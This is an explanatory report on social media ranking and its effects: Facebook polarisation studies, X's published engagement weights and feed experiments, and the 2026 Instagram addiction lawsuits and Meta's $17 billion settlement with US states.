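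Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than what the experiments measured, because they reduced individual users' exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15 per cent for six weeks, whereas social media has affected nearly everybody for more than a decade. He says the results are consistent with social media causing all of the growth in polarisation. But even 20 times 0.03 is only 0.6, a little over half of the growth since 1978, so the stronger claim needs a larger multiplier or a true effect at the far edge of the margin of error.

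Other evidence makes him doubt that social media caused most of it. American polarisation had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Many other countries have adopted the same platforms without a similar rise, and Americans still get much of their partisan news from cable television and talk radio. These facts make Facebook an unlikely main cause, but they are weaker evidence on whether the 2018 weights made political posts more hostile, as Facebook's own staff complained.

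In July 2026 the project published a further experiment, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026). It reports that the average user saw little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and that a small group saw most of it. Removing about 70 per cent of such content from volunteers' feeds for several months had no measurable effect on attitudes. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), called these findings the most rigorous answers yet but warned that platforms might use them to exonerate themselves. The data come from the same election season, when the same emergency measures were in force, so they cannot show how much misinformation people saw in ordinary times.

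Another trial suggests that ranking can slightly affect polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several alternative rankings on social media users and found that, taken together, they reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The effect was statistically significant, but just too small for the 2020 experiments to have detected reliably.

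## Twitter and X: what engagement ranking selects and what users say they want

Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X the following year, is the only major social network that has published the code of its ranking system. It also lets people choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Researchers can therefore compare the feeds, or reorder the ranked one in a volunteer's browser, without the company's permission. By contrast, the Facebook election experiments needed Meta's help at every stage.

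### The weights of 2023

Twitter released its code on 31 March 2023. The most useful part of the release was the weights in its engagement formula, which Twitter published in a separate file because engineers change them too often to keep them in the code. Twitter had revised that file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute described it. No major platform had published its engagement formula before.

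The formula is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of user actions. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent reading of the code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, values a reply at 27 retweets, or a weight of 27. A revision to the weights may explain the difference. The other weights below come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The probabilities are invented to show how the weights affect one post.

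| Predicted action | Weight | Probability for this user | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Click through to a profile | 12 | 0.5% | 0.060 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | 0.2% | 0.150 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 |
| Total | | | 0.294 |

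This user is ten times as likely to like the post as to reply to it, yet the two reply terms account for 70 per cent of the positive points. As with Facebook's points, an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one, unless the user is also likely to press "not interested" or report the post.

The negative weights limit this only when people use the buttons. "Not interested" has a weight of -74 and a reply has a weight of 13.5, so one expected press of the button cancels about five and a half expected replies. A post can annoy many readers and still gain if most of them argue with it instead of rejecting it. The Knight First Amendment Institute saw the high negative weight as good news for individuals, because users could improve their own feeds by taking a little time to reject posts.

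The code also showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of posts from paying subscribers by two to four. Their reach didn't necessarily rise by the same factor, because it also depends on how users respond once a post appears. Only Twitter could have measured the effect. The company withheld the trained models, the data behind them and most of the software for detecting posts that break its rules, so outsiders could read the formula but couldn't use it to find out why a particular post had spread.

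### What X disclosed in 2026

The code X published in January 2026 includes a transformer adapted from Grok, the language model of Musk's AI company. In one important respect, this release disclosed less about the ranking than the 2023 one. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X removed the weights "for security reasons" and published nothing about the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that such releases create a pretence of transparency because nobody can use them to audit the system.

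Musk had promised a new release every four weeks, PPC Land reports. On 15 May, X (2026) added a version of the ranking process that outsiders could run from end to end. In August it published the weights again, in a code release 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one, Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X let outside specialists review the code before publishing it, and began testing a page where some users can see labels that may limit the reach of their posts. It still withheld the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules, arguing that spammers would exploit them.

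According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, blogger JOPR's AI-assisted account of the August code, the transformer predicts about sixty things for each of a few thousand candidate posts, such as whether this user will reply, copy the link, mute the author or keep looking, and for how long. These predictions go into the weighted sum.

X then adjusts the scores. Posts from strangers keep 75 per cent of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent, a third 43.75 per cent, and later ones progressively less, down to a floor of 25 per cent. X may also move one little-seen post from a small account up towards around fifteenth place to learn whether people like it. It selects 50 posts and shows 35, which leaves a margin for posts that fail later checks.

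In August a like still had a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had fallen to 5. *X reveals what makes posts go viral*, in Business Today, lists weights of −234 for a report, −59 for muting an author, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for blocking. If a reply's weight was 13.5 in 2023, it has fallen from 27 times that of a like to 10 times. One "not interested" now cancels between eight and nine replies, up from five and a half, though the 2023 weight may have covered several kinds of negative feedback that X now weights separately.

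The weights multiply the chance that one particular viewer will act, and don't count what others have already done. The widely circulated claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, is therefore a misreading. JOPR points out that, according to the code, rare actions need larger weights to have any effect on the score, so a large weight on replies isn't enough to show that replies dominate the feed. If people like posts ten times as often as they reply, for example, giving replies ten times the weight makes the two terms about equal.

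The 2026 formula also counts the time a user spends looking at a post, which the 2023 formula appeared to leave out. Each predicted second adds 0.004, so ten seconds are worth as much as an 8 per cent chance of a like. The reward is small, but the Knight First Amendment Institute had been pleased not to find this kind of passive signal. Published weights also go out of date quickly. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an outsider's running commentary on the releases, records the weight on "not interested" moving from −43.2 in August to −47.5 in late September.

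### The Milli audit: two timelines for the same person

Ranking weights show what a company rewards, but measuring their effect on what people see requires data from real feeds. Smitha Milli and colleagues collected such data in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (PNAS Nexus, 2025). With a browser extension, they collected about ten tweets from the top of each of 806 users' ranked timelines and about ten of the newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Each participant then judged tweets from both sets. Because the study compared the two sets within each person's account, differences in politics or habits between participants can't explain differences between the sets.

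Participants reported which emotions each tweet's author expressed and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and whether reading the tweet had changed their own view of that side. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

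| Share of political tweets | Chronological timeline | Ranked timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Express anger | 52% | 62% |
| Express hostility to the other side | 38% | 46% |

Participants said the political tweets in the ranked timeline made them feel worse about their political opponents. The ranking clearly added anger, but more than half the political tweets from accounts people had chosen to follow were angry even without it.

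Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected, even though those tweets earned engagement. People sometimes give respectable answers to surveys, but that doesn't easily explain the difference, since these users had no obvious reason to do so only about politics.

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline by pooling each person's tweets from the first two and ranking them by whether the person wanted to see more like them. It had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline. But people tended to want tweets from their own side, so ranking by stated preference removed more of the other side's tweets and could strengthen echo chambers. The timeline also drew on only some twenty tweets per person, and nobody used it as their feed over time, so the audit can't show whether people would have stayed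 on the platform.

### Angry replies and X's repair

A second study links the gap between feeds and stated values to replies. Ziv Epstein of Stanford University and his colleagues collected both feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked them about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance. People followed accounts that broadly reflected their values, but the posts that X amplified often went against them, according to Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X*. The mismatch was most evident through replies, though these made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions. It was also greater for Democrats. Epstein stressed that the study was observational. It didn't vary how much weight the ranking gave to replies, and the researchers don't know whether Democrats reply more to posts they dislike or simply had more of them to reply to.

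X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, accepted the diagnosis but said it was out of date. "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor," he wrote on 18 August 2026, in a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. He said the company had known that angry replies led people to see more ragebait. In July it had given the predictor "a 15x boost" for posts by friends, and he claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

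The published code shows a smaller change than that. JOPR found that when two people follow each other, the code adds a bonus of 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making it four times as large. The bonus applies only to original posts and matters most when the model predicts that a reply is likely. X kept the reward for arguing with strangers but gave conversations between friends a larger one. That may well work, since a feed has limited room, but nobody outside X has checked Bier's figure.

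By 2018, Facebook's staff had traced a similar problem to comments. X disclosed in 2023 that its ranking gave replies a large weight and, according to Bier, corrected the effect in July 2026.

### A model of how keen minorities steer a ranking

Engagement ranking can lift extreme posts when angry readers reply to them. It can also do so without any anger, if people with strong views engage more often. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) formally modelled this second route and tested it on volunteers.

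The model places users and news articles at one of five political positions, from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right). Users arrive one at a time, see a list of *N* articles and click on one. The chance that a user clicks an article depends on its rank and on how well it suits her:

chance of a click ∝ β^(N − rank) × C(article's position, user's position)

Here β measures how much attention an article loses by moving down one place in the ranking, and C is the probability that someone with her position would choose an article with that position if rank had no effect. After clicking, she may "highlight" the article by liking or sharing it, with a probability H that also depends on her position and the article's.

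A click then updates the ranking by adding 1 to the article's popularity, or 1 + η if the reader also highlights the article, so η is the reward for active engagement. The left, the centre and the right each have their own ranking. A reader's action counts in full in her own group's ranking and is multiplied by (1 − λ) in the other two. Everyone therefore sees the same list when λ is 0, while each group's list depends only on its own members' actions when λ is 1.

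The amplification depends on three assumptions: that people favour items near the top, prefer articles from their own side, and highlight more if their views are extreme. D'Ignazi and colleagues tested all three with 432 Americans, who read news on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. They estimated β at 1.09, which makes the first of ten articles about 2.2 times as likely to attract a click as the last. People with extreme views highlighted about half of the articles they clicked, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for everyone else.

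The reward gives extreme users more influence over the ranking. A click adds 1 + ηH to an article's popularity on average. With no reward, an extreme user and a moderate one each add 1. With η at 100, and H at 0.50 for the extreme user and 0.35 for the moderate, they add 51 and 36. The extreme user now counts for about 1.4 times as much, and articles she likes rise to places where moderates click on them too. A larger reward would hardly increase her advantage, which is already close to its limit, the ratio of 0.50 to 0.35. This helps to explain why personalisation had a stronger effect than the reward in the simulations, since under full personalisation (λ = 1) no users from the other side are left to offset her influence.

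In a second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed as earlier participants clicked. Some lists had neither feature (λ = 0, η = 0) and others had both at full strength (λ = 1, η = 100). With both features, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20 per cent among left- and right-leaning readers, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news. Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly. Centrist articles fell from an average rank of 2.4 on the lists with neither feature to 5.5 on the list for right-leaning readers.

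This experiment changed personalisation and the reward together, so only the simulations separate their effects. It also had just three independent lists for each topic and setting, too few for a significance test that treats each list as one observation. Every participant had to click on an article, and a highlight worth a hundred extra clicks is a severe test. X's system differs from the model because it ranks by what it predicts each person will do, not by a running count. The model therefore shows that the mechanism can work with realistic readers, but not how strong it is on X. It covers what people read, not whether they changed their minds.

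### Moving hostile posts up and down

In a 2025 *Science* paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether such posts change people's feelings. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers on X installed a browser extension that intercepted the ranked feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic statement, such as support for partisan violence or undemocratic practices. The extension then reordered the feed without changing X itself.

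One experiment moved these posts lower in people's feeds and another moved them higher, each with a comparison group. After ten days, people who saw less hostility felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. Each shift was a little over 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers estimate that this equals about three years of the national trend in these feelings.

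This experiment is the best evidence that the order of posts on X can alter affective polarisation, because only the order changed. But it lasted just ten days, and nobody knows whether the effect would have faded by the following month or grown with a year of use. The volunteers were willing to let software read their feeds, and they took part during a heated campaign. The experiment tested a ranking that the researchers designed to act directly on hostility. X's own system may change people's exposure to hostile posts by much less than the extension did, and if so, its effect on their feelings would also be smaller.

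### Switching the ranked feed on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76 per cent had used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the ranking on for chronological users and switching it off for ranked users. Of those who began, 4,965 completed the final survey.

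| Effect, in percentage points | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

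Switching the ranking on shifted opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the policy and news questions. Switching it off had no detectable effect on opinions. The group that switched it off was about three times as large as the group that switched it on, so a smaller sample doesn't explain the difference. Neither change affected party allegiance or affective polarisation.

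Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They collected the first 100 posts in each feed from some participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the ranked feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. Political activists also had a larger share of posts in the ranked feed (27.3 per cent against 21.5), while news organisations had a smaller one (11.3 per cent against 26.7). People newly exposed to the ranking started to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds as well. Someone who had used the ranking for years would still follow those accounts after switching it off, so their reading would change less than one might expect.

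If this explanation is right, Facebook's chronological-feed experiment is less reassuring, because it tested only the effect of taking a ranking away. But the explanation rests on a difference of about ten people in who followed conservative accounts, between two groups of fewer than 300 each. The people who could switch the ranking on had also earlier chosen to avoid it, and they were older, better educated and keener on news than the rest. Adjusting for these traits left the result unchanged, but people who seek out a chronological feed may also differ in ways no survey recorded. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views barely changing.

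Piccardi's team found an effect on affective polarisation and Gauthier's did not, but they tested different changes. Piccardi's team moved only hostile posts, while Gauthier's replaced one whole feed with another that had more entertainment, more activists and less news. The Milli audit found a lot of hostility even in the chronological feed. Opinions on a current investigation may also shift more easily than a person's feelings about a party.

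### Owner, politics and code

The dates make it difficult to attribute these findings to Musk, who endorsed Trump in July 2024. The Milli audit took place four months after he bought the company, and the switching experiment took place a year before his endorsement. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study, which found that the ranking Twitter introduced in 2016, under its previous owners, already favoured right-wing content.

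A commentary in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk wouldn't need to give political instructions for the feed to favour populists, because a model trained on engagement learns that anger holds attention, and populists are good at provoking anger. This is consistent with the audit and the formal model, but it is an argument about what such a system would learn, not a measurement of X's, and it doesn't rule out deliberate changes. Between 2022 and 2026 the owner, staff, user base, weights and ranking model all changed, and so did American politics. A conservative tilt in the feed could come from any of these changes, or from a larger supply of conservative posts.

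Outsiders can compare X's feeds on a given day with some confidence, as the Milli audit did. Effects on attitudes are harder to establish, and neither experiment that found them lasted longer than about seven weeks. All the field data predate the Grok-based ranker of January 2026. X could separate the causes by running the 2023 weights and the current ones on the same posts for randomly chosen users. Outsiders would need the company's servers and consent to run this test.

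## Instagram: compulsive use, internal research and the American court cases

While the evidence on Facebook and X is mostly about politics, the American lawsuits over Instagram are mostly about the time people spend on the app. Thousands of plaintiffs, including most US states, say that Instagram's recommendations, along with features such as endless scrolling and notifications, led children to use it compulsively. In 2026 two juries and a judge ruled against Meta, and the company agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle the states' claims.

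### Heavy use, habit, compulsive use and addiction

People use the word "addiction" for at least four things. Heavy use means spending a lot of time on an app, which a company can measure from its logs. A habit means that using an app today makes a person more likely to use it tomorrow, whether or not she minds. Compulsive use is use that continues against a person's own wishes or despite harm to her. Clinical addiction is a diagnosis, which implies severe impairment and an inability to stop. A student who happily messages her friends for three hours a day is a heavy user with a habit. Another who scrolls for forty minutes every night after resolving to sleep may be a compulsive user, though she spends far less time on the app.

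Surveys of teenagers tend to measure only the first of these. Pew, an American polling organisation, found in December 2025 that 36 per cent of US teenagers used at least one of five large platforms "almost constantly", according to The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*. That figure doesn't show how many of those teenagers would like to use the apps less.

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song came closer to measuring compulsion in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They paid some participants to cut their social media use for a few weeks, and gave some a tool for limiting their own future screen time. The paid participants still used social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming. The limits also reduced use substantially, which points to a problem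 of self-control, because people who always kept to their plans would not need them.

The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. On that estimate, a person who spends 100 minutes a day on these apps would spend 69 if she could keep to her own plans. The figure is an average across all participants' use and doesn't mean that 31 per cent of users are addicted. The participants were adults, and the estimate isn't specific to Instagram.

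An internal Meta document cited at the Los Angeles trial showed that only 1.1 per cent of teenage users had used Instagram's daily limit. Perhaps few teenagers wanted a limit. Or many who would benefit from one may never look for it, since Allcott and his co-authors found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. Participants in that study didn't have to look for the tool, because it was put in front of them. The 1.1 per cent figure doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that an optional limit changes little for teenagers as a whole.

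### The objection to the word "addiction"

Some researchers reject the addiction label for most users. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who has set out both sides of the dispute. Those who accept the label say that compulsive use, like recognised addictions, involves loss of control, symptoms resembling withdrawal, and continued use despite harm. They want a diagnosis so that people can get treatment.

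Their opponents reply that the evidence for a true neurological dependency is weak and inconsistent. The research relies heavily on self-reports, and other teams have not replicated the findings. Many heavy users show clinical impairment only if they already had other problems, so it is hard to say that the app caused it. Psychologists also disagree about whether any behaviour other than gambling can be an addiction if it doesn't involve a substance, and no blood test or similar marker can settle the question.

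Nesi thinks the word "addiction" may fit a small number of people whose use severely impairs their lives and who can't stop, but is wrong for the vast majority, including most children. She also argues that calling everyone who uses Instagram a lot an addict moves attention from the design of the product to the diagnosis of individuals, and makes the claim that a company harmed particular children less precise and easier to dismiss.

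Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt and has long opposed these lawsuits, cites Nesi's view as evidence that the verdicts rest on a mistaken premise. Nesi does not go that far. She says that reserving the addiction label for the worst cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable. The Los Angeles case concerned one young woman who claimed severe harm, and a jury could believe her without believing that ordinary users are addicted. Nesi's argument is a stronger objection to remedies that treat every teenager alike than to this verdict. Masnick says that broad restrictions harm the many young people social media helps, and that children in real difficulty need something else.

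### What the court record contains

The material from these cases does not all carry the same weight. An allegation is a plaintiff's claim. An exhibit is a document that lawyers put before the court, often one page out of thousands. Testimony is what witnesses say under oath. A finding is what a jury or judge decides after hearing both sides.

The broadest claims about Meta's internal research are still allegations. According to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta's $17B settlement* (2026), the states alleged that Meta's researchers had documented links between Instagram and depression, anxiety and body-image concerns among young people, while the company publicly played down the harm. They said Meta had designed infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, likes and appearance-altering filters to exploit adolescents' vulnerabilities. California's lawyer summed up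 the business model as "hook", "hold", "harvest" (users' data) and "hide" (the harm). Meta denied wrongdoing and settled less than ten days into the trial, before a jury had ruled on the states' claims.

The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) quotes a Meta document shown at the Los Angeles trial: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to a second exhibit, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to come back to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age is 13. These exhibits are good evidence that people at Meta wanted young users and tracked how often they came back, but they don't show that staff knew the app was making those children ill.

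Witnesses disagreed about whether heavy use of Instagram was addiction. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called extreme use "problematic" but denied that it was addiction, according to The News International's *'Addictive by design'*. Mark Zuckerberg accepted that internal documents showed Meta knew children under 13 were on the app. He said he had wanted faster progress in identifying them, but that the company had eventually reached the right place. Evidence from experts and executives also suggested that Meta valued young users because they were likely to stay for years.

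That last point is hard to explain by short-term measurement alone. Eleven-year-olds have little money to spend, so a company that cared only about this quarter's advertising would have less reason to recruit them than one that cared about retention over a decade. A habit formed early may last, so in this case a longer commercial horizon could increase the risk to children.

### The two March verdicts

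The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old known in court as Kaley or K.G.M., began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said recommendations, autoplay and constant notifications had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia (an obsessive worry about appearance) and suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers based their case on the design of the apps rather than the content she saw, which made it harder for the companies to avoid liability.

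After a seven-week trial and more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found on 25 March 2026 that Meta and Google had designed their apps negligently and failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, because it found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Meta was responsible for 70 per cent of the total, or $4.2 million, and Google for $1.8 million. Snap and TikTok had settled with the plaintiff before the trial. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the verdict as the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products.

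Meta's lawyers blamed the plaintiff's difficult home life, and the company said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google argued that YouTube is a streaming platform, not social media. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July.

The jury's finding concerns one person and can't show how many other teenagers Instagram has harmed. The jury also had to weigh her family circumstances without a comparison group. But jurors saw internal documents and heard executives cross-examined, and researchers who study these platforms from outside can almost never do either.

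A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The jury's central finding was that Meta had misrepresented how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. Much of the case concerned sexual predators, so the sum can't be used to measure the harm from compulsive use.

In a second phase of the New Mexico case, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. He compared the harm to factory pollution because it spreads from the platforms to families, schools and hospitals. Hay, Knauth and Jones (2026) report in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* that Meta had argued that it was not interfering with any public right and that the state's children also used other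 companies' apps. Meta said it would appeal.

Biedscheid's order, which would last five years, limits users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, and requires warnings and restrictions on notifications. Although he found that the platforms' design, including its addictive algorithms, was harming children, he did not order the changes the state had also wanted to the algorithm, infinite scroll and autoplay. He repeatedly explained that federal law prevented him from doing so, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

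### The August settlement, term by term

The states' trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. It grew out of a nationwide investigation that began in 2021 and lawsuits filed in 2023. On 26 August, a day after Mosseri testified and before Zuckerberg was due to, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several US territories. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge approved the agreement the same day for the 29 states whose cases she was hearing. States with cases elsewhere, such as Massachusetts, had to seek approval from their own courts.

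The main changes for users under 18 are below. They come from the California attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), and the Massachusetts attorney general's, *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026), with details from The Indian Express and The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026).

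| Term | How it applies | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, not counting messages or long videos | On by default; only a parent can lift it | Time |
| No access from midnight to 6 am, except to messages | On by default; only a parent can lift it | Time |
| Pauses after 15 minutes without a break, and after 60 and 90 minutes in total | Automatic | Time |
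| No notifications from 10 pm to 7 am, or from 8 am to 3 pm on school days | On by default | Notifications |
| No counts of likes or reactions | On by default | Display |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | On by default | Display |
| Prompts offering to turn off autoplay | The teenager chooses | How the next video starts |
| A home feed that is not personalised | The teenager chooses, or a supervising parent requires it | Ranking |

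Other terms deal with safety. Teenagers' accounts will be private by default, and adults they haven't connected with won't be able to message them. Meta must answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and keep its existing measures against material on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. It also agreed not to make misleading statements about its safety features.

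All of this depends on knowing which users are teenagers. Meta has a year to build a system that misclassifies as adults no more than 3 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds and no more than 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds. If a new user's age is unverified after 14 days, Meta must treat the account as a teenager's, whatever age the user gave.

An auditor chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of states will have access to staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit for people who work on platform safety, said the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If so, the public still won't be able to check whether the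 changes work. The Korea Times reports that the auditor will serve for ten years, but the office of the Illinois Attorney General, which joined the settlement, says five. The daily limit lasts for five years, so Meta could be free to drop it while still paying the states.

Most of the product changes are due within four to six months, and the age checks within a year. The first useful evidence of their effects will therefore come in 2027, six years after the states began to investigate.

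### Which terms reach the ranking

Only one term in the table changes how Instagram orders posts, and it applies only to teenagers who choose it or whose parents require it. The published terms do not require Meta to change the weights in its ranking score or to stop training its models on what teenagers watch longest, and they leave infinite scroll in place.

Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights called the feed option "a major missed opportunity". She told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that few users change default settings and that the requirement covers only the home feed. She also thinks a chronological feed is a poor alternative, because users dislike it and it may not serve them better. She would have preferred to let people build their own recommendations from subjects and accounts they explicitly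 select.

Teenagers' low uptake of the daily limit supports her first point. If they adopted the new feed at the same rate, about one in ninety would use it. Her second point is more open to dispute. In the 2020 election experiment, people given a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, so a feed that teenagers find duller might suit those who want to stop scrolling, though it would do little for those who want better recommendations.

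The time limits may still affect what Meta gains from its ranking. If a teenager would otherwise spend three hours a day on Instagram, a more absorbing feed can't gain any more of her time once the two-hour limit stops her, so Meta loses that reason to build one. But Meta can still gain time from a teenager who spends fifty minutes a day, until she reaches two hours. Because long videos don't count towards the limit, Meta also has a reason to steer heavy users towards them. The auditor should make this one of the first things it checks.

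The two-hour daily limit is also a commercial compromise. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations, Meta's limit falls to one hour per app and the night-time block runs from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, urged rivals to adopt the framework at once "because teens move fluidly across dozens of apps", according to MLex (2026). His argument serves Meta, but the obstacle he describes is real. If one company blocks teenagers at 10 pm and its competitors don't, the teenagers may simply switch apps. The students who would pay to have Instagram removed from their whole campus, but not to quit by themselves, faced the same problem.

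### What the settlement costs Meta

The headline figure of $17.1 billion is a maximum. About $12 billion is guaranteed over ten years, and Meta owes the other $5 billion only if the three rivals accept similar restrictions and payments. The total includes $459 million for older claims about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that misused Facebook data. Meta put the total at $18 billion, apparently because it counted a large award to Texas, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

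Jackson puts the cost at about three months of Meta's profit. Spread over ten years, that is roughly nine days' profit a year. Meta had also told investors to expect capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026 alone, according to Financial Express' *Meta, Google hit with $6M verdict over dangerous designs for kids*. The maximum payment is no more than 15 per cent of that spending.

A payment of this kind does little to change ranking decisions, because once Meta has agreed to it, another minute of a teenager's time earns the company as much as before. The prospect of future liability could change them more. Meta's $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles verdict is trivial on its own, but roughly 3,000 lawsuits were pending in the federal courts, and if Meta lost the same amount in each, it would owe about $12.6 billion. Many would fail or settle for less, but a company that expects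 more such verdicts has a financial reason to reduce compulsive use before more plaintiffs sue.

### The autumn trial that ended without a verdict

The settlement didn't cover claims by individuals and school districts. A second test case was due for trial in Los Angeles in the autumn. The plaintiffs were S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. They said autoplay, infinite scroll and other features had caused compulsive habits that led to depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, after jury selection had begun.

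That left Snap, the maker of Snapchat, as the only defendant. On 2 November, two days before opening statements, the plaintiffs' lawyers announced that Snap had settled too (The Straits Times, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, 2026), so there was no verdict. Other test cases had also ended early. One plaintiff settled with three of the companies in the summer and dropped the claims against Meta, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all four.

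By early November 2026, K.G.M.'s case was still the only individual one in this litigation to have reached a jury. People close to Meta said the company settled with K.D.B. for business reasons. Each settlement may bring a plaintiff money sooner, but it also keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. Until more cases reach a jury, nobody can tell whether the first verdict was typical.

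### Whether design liability reaches protected speech

Judge Biedscheid cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons not to order changes to Meta's algorithm. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects free speech from the government. Critics of the lawsuits think these two laws should also have stopped much of the rest of the litigation.

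Critics of the lawsuits start from the idea that arranging posts is a form of editing. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about content because they "give the feed a particular expressive quality". On this view, a court that penalises a company for choosing absorbing posts is penalising an editor. The law professors Jane Bambauer and Eugene Volokh extended the argument to layout and features. They argued in a brief to Massachusetts' highest court, which Volokh summarised in *Friend-of-the-Court Brief in Massachusetts' Social Media Addiction Lawsuit Against Instagram*, that the Constitution presumptively protects choices about how to craft and format an expressive product. Masnick makes a similar argument about Section 230, saying that lawyers have relabelled decisions about other people's posts as "product design defects". Design and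 content are hard to separate, because autoplay holds a viewer only if something she wants to watch comes next.

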